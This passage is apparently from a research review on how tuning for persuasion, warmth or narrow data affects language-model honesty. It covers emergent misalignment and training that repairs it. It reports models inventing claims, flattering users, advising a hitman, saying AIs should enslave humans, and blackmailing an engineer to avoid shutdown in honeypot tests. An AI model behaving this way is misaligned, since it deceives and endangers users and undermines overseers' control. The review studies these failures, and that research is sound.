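That instruction was also the most persuasive of the eight they tried. It worked mainly by making the models say more. The March 2025 GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation under it and fewer than 10 otherwise, and across the different instructions each extra claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated what the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would do:

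| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Inaccurate claims | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Based on these figures, the most persuasive chatbot would give a listener about 15.5 accurate claims instead of 4.7, and about 6.6 inaccurate ones instead of 0.9. Roughly a third of the extra claims would be inaccurate.

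The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims. Once the team accounted for the total number of claims, the number of inaccurate ones no longer predicted persuasion. Telling the largest Llama to use made-up information also didn't make it more persuasive, but this test was weak because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

In a follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than every group of skilled human persuaders they tested, including world-champion debaters. When they limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it lost its lead over debaters who had practised against it. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation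 in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Listeners' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false.

### Why appeal and accuracy come apart

Tuning puts honesty at risk, like any quality the reward leaves out, but only when a false reply is more appealing than a true one.

A reward that ignores truth explains the persuasion results well. Suppose that each claim, true or false, moves a listener by 0.3 points, and that a model has 15 true claims to support its position. After using all 15, it can still increase its reward by 0.3 points with each claim it invents. If the reward also deducted more than 0.3 points for each false claim, the model would score highest by stopping at 15. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) gives a similar explanation for its own models, which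 behaved worse after reinforcement learning that rewarded only changes in belief. The reward favoured whatever moved people most, whether the method was honest or not. The paper attributes some of the fabrication to deception and some to ordinary mistakes.

This can't explain the warmth study, which didn't use a reward that could leave anything out. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly often soften the truth, tell white lies and avoid conflict, so a model that learns warmth may learn these habits too. They also suggest that human raters may have taught the original models to put warmth before correctness, and that further training could strengthen this tendency. Warm models did worst with sad or mistaken users, which fits both ideas, since a kind writer might hesitate to contradict such people.

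*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a geometric version of the first idea. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and a trait such as warmth may correspond to a direction in the space of these lists. If the directions for warmth and for compliance with requests are at an angle θ, moving a distance s towards warmth also moves the model s × cos θ towards compliance. At 90 degrees, adding warmth would not affect compliance, and at 60 degrees, the model would move half as far towards compliance as towards warmth. Training with a less agreeable persona (the character a model acts out) kept the models warm and harmed their safety less than ordinary warmth training did. In three of four models, it also brought the two directions closer to a right angle than ordinary warmth training did. But ordinary warmth training had itself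 reduced the overlap compared with the original models, so the geometry can't fully explain the harm to safety. The results also concern compliance with unsafe requests, not agreement with false beliefs.

Sometimes persuasion does conflict with honesty, and no better reward or training text would remove the conflict. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for conspiracy theories. Telling the chatbots to use only accurate information made them far less persuasive. In the example above, this is like arguing for a position that hardly any solid facts support.

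### When asking for honesty removed the cost

If the main problem is a reward that omits truth, rewarding truth should help. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* tested this most directly. It found that combining guidance on which strategies to use, a stronger starting model and a reward that took account of how the model persuaded could improve both behaviour and persuasiveness, even in smaller models. Because it combined three changes, we can't credit the improvement to the reward alone. In Microsoft's search adverts, penalising tempting but unsupported phrases kept the adverts accurate while clicks still rose.

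Hackenburg's first study suggests an easier remedy, which is to combine two methods. Training a model to imitate good conversations made its claims more accurate, and using a reward model to select its replies made them more persuasive. If the two effects on accuracy add up, combining the methods would make the model about 2.6 points more persuasive and 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the original.

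For warmth, Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They tested neither. Shi and colleagues did test instructions that asked for warmth but warned against agreeing with mistakes. The table compares them with a plain instruction and with the general request for warmth from Ibrahim's study, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama:

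| Instruction | Counselling score, out of 5 | MASK | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.47 | 50% | 74% |
| Warm | 4.67 | 38% | 58% |
| Warm, with a warning against agreeing with mistakes | 3.77 | 76% | 80% |

With the warning, the model was warmer and more accurate than under the plain instruction, but it kept only about a quarter of the gain in warmth. In a separate test, it still gave the sycophantic answer to 85% of the questions, compared with 96% under the plain instruction.

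Penalizing dishonesty can also make models more honest. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), simulated merchants lost reputation when they lied, but the worst offenders still alternated between honesty and lying. They became consistently honest when they were given a short note after each drop in their score to reconsider what might have caused it. The note didn't mention honesty. When a different note stated the rule against lying, merchants were honest even when lying had no penalty.

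Explicit rules and well-designed penalties can therefore prevent much of the loss of honesty when a truthful reply can also succeed. Costello's chatbots had no such reply, and a company with a poor product is in much the same position. If the company adds a strong enough honesty term, its adverts will probably sell less, because some earlier sales depended on buyers believing something false.

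## Can tuning on a narrow preference change a model's behaviour everywhere?

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of data can make it behave harmfully across many unrelated topics, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. This would be harder to catch than the failures of models tuned for sales or warmth. A sales model that misdescribes a product fails at its own job, and models tuned for warmth made their extra mistakes in ordinary conversation, where a developer would look first. A developer would be less likely to notice that a model trained to write adverts also gave worse advice about marriage or medicine. The training data that produce emergent misalignment are usually bad in themselves, such as code with security holes, but in one experiment they reflected only a matter of taste.

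### A model with bad taste

In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on short exchanges about topics such as music, architecture and atmospheres. In each exchange, a user asks an open question about taste and the model says it likes something few people enjoy, such as out-of-tune recorder solos. Nothing in the data is harmful, deceptive or disobedient. Woodruff then asked the tuned model the standard questions for detecting emergent misalignment, which include how to make money quickly and what it would do as ruler of the world. On average, 15.9% of its answers were misaligned.

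The idea for the experiment came from models that had become misaligned after training on medical disinformation, lies or cheating. When Woodruff asked about their tastes, they tended to name unpopular things, and they were much more likely than ordinary models to claim any taste at all. The experiment tested whether training a model to have unpopular tastes would also make it misaligned.

The main control was a second dataset in which the model voiced popular tastes, in the same contexts and just as forcefully. Training on it caused notably less misalignment, so voicing opinions can't by itself explain the result. Unpopular tastes still had the effect when Woodruff tried milder answers and longer ones that explained the taste. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

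Readers of the post reasonably objected that the model may have become contrary rather than harmful. Accordion polka remixes and the theory that the Earth is flat are both unpopular. A model that had learned to say whatever most people dislike would give shocking answers about gender roles or ideal dinner guests without any further change. One reader suggested testing the model on advice that is unpopular but sound. For example, Claude advises against simply following your passion when choosing a career. A contrary model should agree, while a harmful one should tell people to follow their passion. Another reader wanted the model to sound sheepish about its bad taste, because someone who names an awful band with a smirk wants a reaction, while someone who is embarrassed just likes the band.

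The model's behaviour can do harm even if the objection is right, because some of the standard questions ask for advice, and a user who follows dangerous advice gets hurt whether the model is malicious or only different. But the objection does affect what a company should conclude. Woodruff trained the model to express tastes that people don't share, whereas companies train on what people click, rate highly or come back to, which is closer to the popular tastes in the control.

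### Insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) discovered the effect by accident. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, they describe fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole, without mentioning it. The tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and that a user who was fed up with her husband should consider hiring a hitman.

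To measure this, the team asked eight open questions many times and had GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment but was still coherent. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the team had picked these eight questions because they showed interesting behaviour. The rate of misaligned answers was much lower on 48 questions fixed in advance.

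| Model | Extra training | Questions | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | Eight selected | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | Eight selected | 20% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 48 fixed in advance | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | Selected | About 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | Unpopular tastes | From the original study | 15.9% |

Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code model with three others. The first was trained on secure code and stayed well behaved, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause the effect. The second was trained to comply with harmful requests. It didn't generally volunteer harmful ideas, while the insecure-code model usually still refused such requests. The third was trained on the same insecure code, but with users asking for it, for instance to teach a security class, and the broad misalignment did not appear. Betley and colleagues conclude that the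 effect depends on the intent that the training answers seem to reveal, not just on their content.

This last control is the most informative of the three, but it doesn't always work. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, repeated it with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the requested version. The effect is weak in a model of this size, so chance and the choice of judge have more influence on the result.

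Betley's team also found that the format of a question affects how often a tuned model gives misaligned answers. They trained models on number sequences generated by a model that had been told to be evil. The sequences often contained numbers such as 666 and 911. The tuned models gave far more misaligned answers when a question was laid out like the training examples. The insecure-code model also gave misaligned answers more often when asked to reply in a code format.

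### What the training examples reveal about the writer

One explanation is that fine-tuning works like evidence about who is writing. A language model is trained on text by all sorts of people, and it predicts text better if it infers what sort of person wrote it. An answer with a hidden security hole suggests a careless or malicious writer, who would also answer other questions badly.

A simplified calculation shows how weak hints can add up. Suppose the model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the writer is decent, and that a reckless writer is only 5% more likely than a decent one to produce each training answer. After 100 such answers, the odds that the writer is reckless have grown by a factor of 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, and are now about 4 to 3 in favour. If the user has asked for insecure code, however, a decent writer would supply it too, so the answer doesn't change the odds. Training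 doesn't literally perform this calculation, but the calculation explains why the same code could have opposite effects in two settings. It also suggests why training on bad taste might be enough to change a model's behaviour elsewhere, if provocative people are a little more likely than others to praise recorder solos played out of tune.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They first showed that training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance also caused the effect, so it isn't limited to code. Subtly wrong advice caused it slightly more than obviously wrong advice. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice gave a list that began with robbing a bank.

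They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into separate features, here about 2.1 million of them. The search had four steps:

1. Record how active each feature is on the test questions, before and after fine-tuning on bad answers.
2. Keep the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.
3. Add each of these artificially to the original model to see whether it causes misalignment, and subtract it from the tuned models to see whether they recover.
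4. Look up the ordinary text in which the surviving features are most active.

Ten features remained. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. The change in its activity separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Several of the other features tracked sarcasm. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model picks up many personas from the text it first learns from, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the personas that would give such advice, because this makes the training examples more probable. On their account, the model then also shows the rest of those personas' behaviour.

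The same thing happened under reinforcement learning, which is closer to how companies tune for clicks. The team rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers, and it too became misaligned on other topics. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy persona". Because a reward is a single number, without the detail a model could copy from an example answer, this broad character must have come largely from the model itself.

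Nadaf gave Qwen the same answers twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the speaker as careful. Because only the description changed, any difference in the model's internal activity came from it. Across four unrelated subjects, these differences lay along a few shared directions in the 5,120-dimensional space the model uses to represent text. The overlap between subjects was about 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions.

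Blocking these directions during fine-tuning on harmful data cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the identified directions to the original model without fine-tuning produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. This is strong evidence that the directions can cause the behaviour. The blocking result is harder to interpret because blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, which left it nothing to generalise. All these results come from one model of modest size.

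### Why a general lesson is easier to learn

The account so far doesn't explain why a model learns more than the narrow lesson. It could become reckless about medicine and stay sensible about everything else. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) show that such a model is possible, but training doesn't naturally produce it.

A model trained on bad medical answers can learn "give bad advice" or "give bad advice if the question is about medicine". Every question in the data is about medicine, so training doesn't reward the model for learning the second rule's extra condition. Soligo and colleagues found a direction inside the model for each solution and compared them. The general one fitted the training data better, was more robust to small disturbances, and had more influence on the model's predictions of ordinary text. They could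 get the narrow solution only by adding a KL divergence term to the training objective. In a survey registered before the results were known, experts had failed to predict that the effects of narrow training would spread like this.

Preference fine-tuning already includes a KL penalty, but developers usually compute it on the prompts they train with. If all of these prompts ask for adverts, the penalty limits how far the adverts can change but doesn't directly limit changes to medical answers.

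### Spread that fades with distance

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that talk of an evil character is misleading. They took 822 questions from a public chatbot site and measured how far each was from the training examples in the original model's internal representation. They then fine-tuned models on harmful data and scored their answers to the questions. The nearer a question was to the training data, the worse the answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 questions before calculating the correlations, so single answers are less predictable than that average suggests.

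They compared these models with ones that were simply instructed to be evil. The instructed models gave many harmful answers, but with no consistent relation to distance. If fine-tuning had activated the same general character, the two groups should have shown similar patterns.

The format of the training data also made a large difference. Li and colleagues rewrote Woodruff's data as programming tasks, so that a short function returned the line about recorder solos, and did the same with bad medical advice. Changing the format but not the content cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. The internal direction linked to misalignment was similar in models trained on medical advice and on unpopular tastes, with a cosine similarity of 0.80, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. The similarity was only −0.12 between the medical-advice model and a model trained on the code version of the tastes.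 Removing the insecure-code model's direction from a model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the medical model's own direction lowered it to 1.3%.

These findings rule out a single switch between good and evil, but they fit a milder version of the persona account. A model may show a character more strongly in situations like the ones where it learned it, as people do with habits. Wang and colleagues had themselves found that different bad datasets strengthened different features and led to different kinds of misbehaviour.

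### How quickly do models recover?

A little good training may repair a model that narrow training has spoiled. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on 6,000 insecure answers and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it on correct health advice instead, which has nothing to do with code, left 0.5% misaligned. In a summary of their results, they put the number of examples needed for full recovery at 200. The model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code, so the unrelated good examples mainly corrected the broader misalignment and did less to correct the insecure coding.

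*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples also seemed to fix a misaligned model almost at once, but that most of that speed came from a difference in length between the good and bad answers. When the lengths were equalised, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A quick recovery is therefore not convincing until somebody has checked for such superficial cues, though this doesn't refute OpenAI's result, which used other data. The paper also questions whether the effect reflects a stable change inside the model.

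### How common is the effect?

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and on insecure code, twice each, and tested them with 240 unfinished sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". They measured the effect as the difference between the secure and insecure versions, because any fine-tuning can damage a model a little. Only two of the 12 models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, showed the effect in both runs. GPT-4o also showed it.

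The misalignment also tended to appear late in training. The researchers saved each model several times during training and looked for the last version with no significant difference from its secure counterpart. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, this version had already learned at least 90% of the coding task. A developer who stopped there would have kept most of the skill and avoided most of the harm, though some misalignment too slight to be significant may have remained. Betley and colleagues were more doubtful about early stopping, because in their runs the coding skill kept improving after misaligned answers began to increase. Outsiders can't save versions of GPT-4o during training, so Schreiber and Goldstein cut its learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill.

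Early stopping failed when models were tuned on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, on average when they had learned less than 40% of the task, and none could learn 90% of it safely. Some of this hardly counts as spreading to new topics, since the training and the test sentences were both partly about safety and harm. Either way, the closer a company's tuning data are to situations where people can get hurt, the less it can rely on stopping in time.

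Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark called EMERGE to separate real spread from things that resemble it. It measures eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. It compares each tuned model with the same model before tuning, so that old faults don't count, and leaves out test questions from the training topic. Twelve of the 13 training sets have a harmless twin with the same prompts and good answers. EMERGE also tests knowledge, arithmetic and the ability to follow instructions, because a model that has become less capable can look dishonest when it is only confused. For each behaviour, the score is

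shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model misbehaved in 10% of answers before tuning and 40% afterwards, the shift is 0.30/0.90, or 0.33.

Across eight open models, the average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The harmless twins produced almost no shift, so the effects of narrow tuning can spread. But Ministral also lost 6.7 points of capability, so its score may partly reflect confusion, and the tuning method may have had little effect on Qwen3.8 because of its unusual design. Coherence fell in every model, and each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

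The EMERGE benchmark found no clear link between model size and susceptibility, while Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were affected more. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the largest model in EMERGE has 70 billion parameters, while the consistent cases in the other study all had more than 200 billion.

EMERGE also shows that the usual eight questions can miss a change. Tuning on insecure code, the dataset that started this research, produced no misaligned answers to those questions in these eight models, yet it raised discrimination by 0.18. A company that checked a tuned model with a few dramatic questions about ruling the world might well conclude that its behaviour had not changed.

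### Flattery and upvotes

Most of these training sets contain answers that a developer would immediately reject. Two are closer to what companies train on, including one of the 13 sets in EMERGE, which teaches sycophancy. Domingues and colleagues found that training on it shifted behaviours other than sycophancy by an average of 0.33, more than twice the shift from incorrect financial advice. A model that learns to flatter can therefore get worse in ways that have little to do with flattery. But the researchers chose the most blatant version of each dataset they could find, and trained the models to imitate written examples. A reward based on thumbs-up ratings usually favours flattery only slightly, and also rewards answers that users liked for good reasons.

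The other set is based on real votes. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) collected human answers to chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site. They trained one model on the most upvoted answer to each question and another on the most downvoted. Both became broadly misaligned, and the model trained on downvoted answers was more misaligned.

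It is surprising that training on good chemistry answers did any harm. The votes are unlikely to be the cause, since the better-liked answers did less damage. A more likely cause is that people on such sites write very differently from a polished assistant, and learning to copy them undoes some of the assistant's earlier training. Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained GPT-4o on harmless human-written data. It became mildly misaligned, but also slightly incoherent. In both Woodruff's experiment and the chemistry one, training on what people like did less damage than training on what they don't, though in the chemistry case it still did some.

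### What this means for clicks and conversations

The obvious test is to tune a model for clicks or engagement and then ask it questions that have nothing to do with either. Meta's papers on AdLlama and on its companion characters report no such test. The benchmark scores in the companion paper measure whether the model kept its abilities, not whether it would give harmful advice, such as telling a bored user to try expired medicines. *Moloch's Bargain* has "emergent misalignment" in its subtitle, but it tested for harm only in the kinds of text its models had learned to write.

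Two other experiments come closer to answering this question, but their results differ. Standard tests mostly didn't detect the change in Williams's manipulative chatbots, while toxicity and bias did shift in the model that Scott and Roberts tuned for Reddit. Neither experiment covers a range of behaviours like the one in EMERGE.

Without a direct test, we have to reason from the explanations, which suggest that the effect depends largely on which texts the reward favours. An advert can win clicks because it is clear or because it promises free shipping that doesn't exist. A decent copywriter would write the first kind, so learning to write it should do little harm elsewhere. The second kind suggests a writer who doesn't care what is true. In OpenAI's experiments with mixed data, the share of bad examples needed to produce broad misalignment was between 25% and 75%, depending on the subject.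 The great majority of Microsoft's unpenalised adverts broke the factual rules, so data like that would be past the threshold, though short false claims about shipping may reveal less about a writer than dangerous health advice does.

The findings on distance suggest that companion models are riskier than advert models. An advert model's training examples are far from the questions people ask when they are ill or desperate. A companion's training conversations already include lonely and unhappy users, so a bad habit could hurt someone without generalising far from the training data. An advert model also usually writes only adverts, so a change in its medical advice would usually not reach anyone. It could reach users if a company trained one general assistant on data from many products. However, Li and colleagues tested only imitation of harmful examples, so the same pattern may not hold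 for training with rewards.

A company with Meta's data could settle much of this cheaply. It could train three copies of a model on the same pairs of adverts: one on the wording that got more clicks, one on the wording that got fewer, and one on a random choice from each pair. If the first copy then answered unrelated questions worse than the third, the cause would be the preference for clicks rather than fine-tuning on adverts in general. The test would need a fair number of answers, because a fault that shows up once in 100 replies has a 5% chance of not appearing in 300. The company could also examine the model's internal activity, because in OpenAI's experiments the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data were bad, even though the tuned model still gave no misaligned answers.

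## Can narrow training in good behaviour make a model better in general?

If training a model on a few thousand pieces of insecure code can make it give worse advice about marriage, training it on a few thousand good answers about one subject might improve its behaviour elsewhere. Some researchers call this effect emergent alignment. Several experiments have found it, but all of them started with models that had plenty of room to improve.

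### Refusing one kind of harmful request

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, started with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained only to be helpful. More than 90% of its replies to harmful requests were unsafe. They fine-tuned copies on 1,000 examples each, half of them ordinary helpful replies and half careful replies to one kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts. They removed harassment examples that also involved weapons and illegal-acts examples that also involved misinformation, so that each copy's fine-tuning data excluded one category of harm.

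Every copy became safer, both overall and in its missing category. Even the worst copy gave harmful replies 56 percentage points less often than the original model.

A larger model had written the careful replies by revising harmful drafts to fit one of four short constitutions, based on consequences, duties, virtues or obedience to humans. The tuned copies tended to agree with ethical statements that matched their constitution, though the pattern was less clear for obedience. For example, a copy trained on consequence-based replies about harassment agreed more with utilitarian claims. This suggests that the copies had learned something about the character behind the replies as well as a habit of refusing.

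Still, the training and test tasks were similar. Helping with harassment and helping with a weapon are both plainly bad, so refusing is a good response to either request. The safety benchmark didn't cover flattery or lying, where refusing doesn't help.

A small experiment for a Harvard course in October 2025 tested whether good behaviour learned in one subject carries over to another where refusing wouldn't help. It trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,000 answers to bioethics questions, written to follow four standard principles of medical ethics, and tested it on environmental policy. GPT-4o's rating of the model's alignment rose from 77.6 to 82.4 out of 100. But the model's coherence rose too, and the improved answers mostly seemed to address the question more directly. Training the same model on its own replies to everyday requests, chosen without regard to ethics, raised its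 alignment rating by 11 points on another set of questions. The bioethics result may therefore reflect clearer answers more than better values.

### Advising someone else

Anthropic has reported transfer to situations less similar to the training. In 2025 it found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to fix this. The researchers used three honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, in this case by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

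The team first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which it resisted the temptation. They then trained it on replies that also discussed the ethics of the situation. The model wrote these replies with extra instructions, which the team removed before training. Finally, they trained it on conversations in which a user asked for advice and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. In these conversations the model faced no dilemma itself and had no tools.

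| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Model resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Model resists and discusses the ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Model advises a user facing a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The introduction to "Teaching Claude Why" gives the last figure as zero, but the detailed results imply about 1%. Either way, training on the advice data worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like the test.

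The advice-trained model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a wider range of failures. Training directly on honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour on such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no honeypot training, a difference that a developer looking only at honeypots would have missed.

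### Why reasons might carry over

A model trained on an example of not blackmailing an engineer could learn many different rules from it, such as that blackmail is wrong, or only that it should ignore compromising emails. In the plain transcripts, the model often passed up the chance to misbehave without discussing it. If the reply explains why coercing someone is wrong, fewer rules fit the example, and the same reason applies to framing a colleague.

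Reasons can also influence a model as it answers, because each word it writes affects the next. After the advice training, Claude responded to the blackmail scenario by listing several options and rejecting blackmail as manipulative before choosing an action. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the advice data taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers, but say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

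The quality of the advice mattered more than its subject. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote the reply to match it. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so a company can't expect much from simply adding conversations about ethics.

The advice data was also broader than it looks. The conversations shared a format, but the team generated dilemmas for every section of the constitution, which is a long description of how Claude should behave. One dilemma was about a copyright dispute. This data is much richer than a record of which advert won more clicks. The team also tried many versions of its data, so the best honeypot score is probably high partly because it was picked from many. The audit results are better evidence that the improvement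 was broad.

### Stories about well-behaved machines

Another approach is to change a model's predictions about how AI systems behave before training it to answer users. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. In the best case, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement remained after later reinforcement learning.

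OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) gives less encouraging results. Midtraining comes between a model's first training on general text and its later training for particular abilities. OpenAI made three copies of a model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well in difficult scenarios and another on the same number about AIs that chose badly. The third skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

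On multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, the copies ranked as expected: the one trained on documents about good AIs did best, and the one trained on documents about bad AIs did worst. The gap was smaller on questions from a safety textbook, which were slightly less similar to the training documents.

On seven chat tests, the copies trained on good and bad documents usually scored similarly. The copy trained on good documents did better on blackmail, while the one trained on bad documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both did at least as well as the third copy on all seven tests. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about misalignment may have helped by drawing attention to the subject, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. On tests where the models acted as agents, such as impossible coding tasks, the three copies' average scores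 did not differ significantly.

The OpenAI documents explained why each AI acted as it did, so including reasons isn't always enough. Unlike OpenAI's documents, Anthropic's described Claude, the character its model would later play. OpenAI also left out the safety training that might have built on the stories. In another study, "Model Spec Midtraining", summarised on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teaching models the content of their written specification improved how they generalised from later alignment training. Documents may therefore work mainly by preparing a model for later training.

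The choice of test may also explain some of the disagreement, since blackmail was one of the few tests where OpenAI's good documents had a clear advantage. OpenAI also warns that such training might make models better at recognising tests rather than better behaved, but OpenAI did not check for this.

### Repairs that hide the damage

Researchers mostly used the standard questions to check whether models had recovered from emergent misalignment after a little good training. The quick recoveries they found may therefore be weaker evidence than they seem that good behaviour spreads easily. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) asked the same questions in ways that resembled the bad training data.

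In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It answered ordinary questions well. None of its answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

They also trained models on insecure code mixed with good conversations, or on insecure code first and good conversations afterwards. The cue for these models was an instruction to write the answer as Python text. Another model was trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. Such training had seemed harmless in the original research. This model's cue was a note saying the question was for a class.

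| Model and training | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% good conversations | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

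Mixing in good data mostly hid the problem, while training on good data afterwards removed nearly all of it. The third row therefore supports a cautious version of the claim that good training can repair a model. The first row is more worrying, because companies normally train on mixtures, and a mixture could contain a little bad data without affecting the results of the usual tests.

A third repair, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look requested, so the model has less reason to treat it as part of its own character. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on a dataset of 90 harmless personal facts that together describe Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, the tuned models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when questions used the training data's format. Most of the inoculated models almost never did. But when the researchers restored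 the training instruction, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", the rate was close to 100%. Telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters also led them to call themselves Hitler in a substantial share of answers.

Training on a model's own replies, or including its reasoning, reduced these hidden effects but did not reliably remove them. Dubiński and colleagues still consider the repairs useful because they usually lower the rate of bad behaviour even when the cue is present.

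Good behaviour can depend on cues as well. In one of Anthropic's honeypots, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude. The effect of its safety training apparently depended partly on the name.

### Do good and harm spread equally easily?

In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, who co-wrote "Conditional misalignment", predicted that good behaviour would spread somewhat as misalignment does, so that narrow training in ethical behaviour would make a misaligned model more ethical in other areas. But he thinks the two differ in practice, because almost any kind of misalignment is bad, while developers want a very particular kind of good behaviour and want it nearly all the time. If a billion people each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting seriously harmful behaviour, about a million of them would meet it. A fall from 22% to 1%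 would therefore be a large improvement but still far from good enough.

A model may also learn more from bad examples than from good ones, if we treat training examples as evidence about who is writing. Suppose a reliable assistant answers ordinary requests well 99.9% of the time and an unreliable one 99% of the time. One bad answer multiplies the odds that the assistant is unreliable by 10, while a good answer multiplies the odds that it is reliable by only 1.009. It therefore takes about 250 good answers to offset one bad one.

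Good answers are more informative in situations where an unreliable assistant would often fail. If such an assistant would behave well in only half of a set of dilemmas, four good answers to those dilemmas would outweigh one bad answer to an ordinary request. This may partly explain why Anthropic's advice data worked with so little text. It can't be the whole explanation, because 10,000 examples of resisting temptation, also in difficult situations, achieved little. A model can fit such examples with a narrow rule without learning anything about its wider character.

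Li and colleagues found that harm from bad training fades on questions further from the training data. Protection from good examples seems to fade too. In 2025 Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Users in the examples sometimes proposed an answer, which was always right, so the model always agreed. It became better at arithmetic but also started to confirm wrong answers, including answers to questions about capital cities and medicine that it could answer correctly when asked directly.

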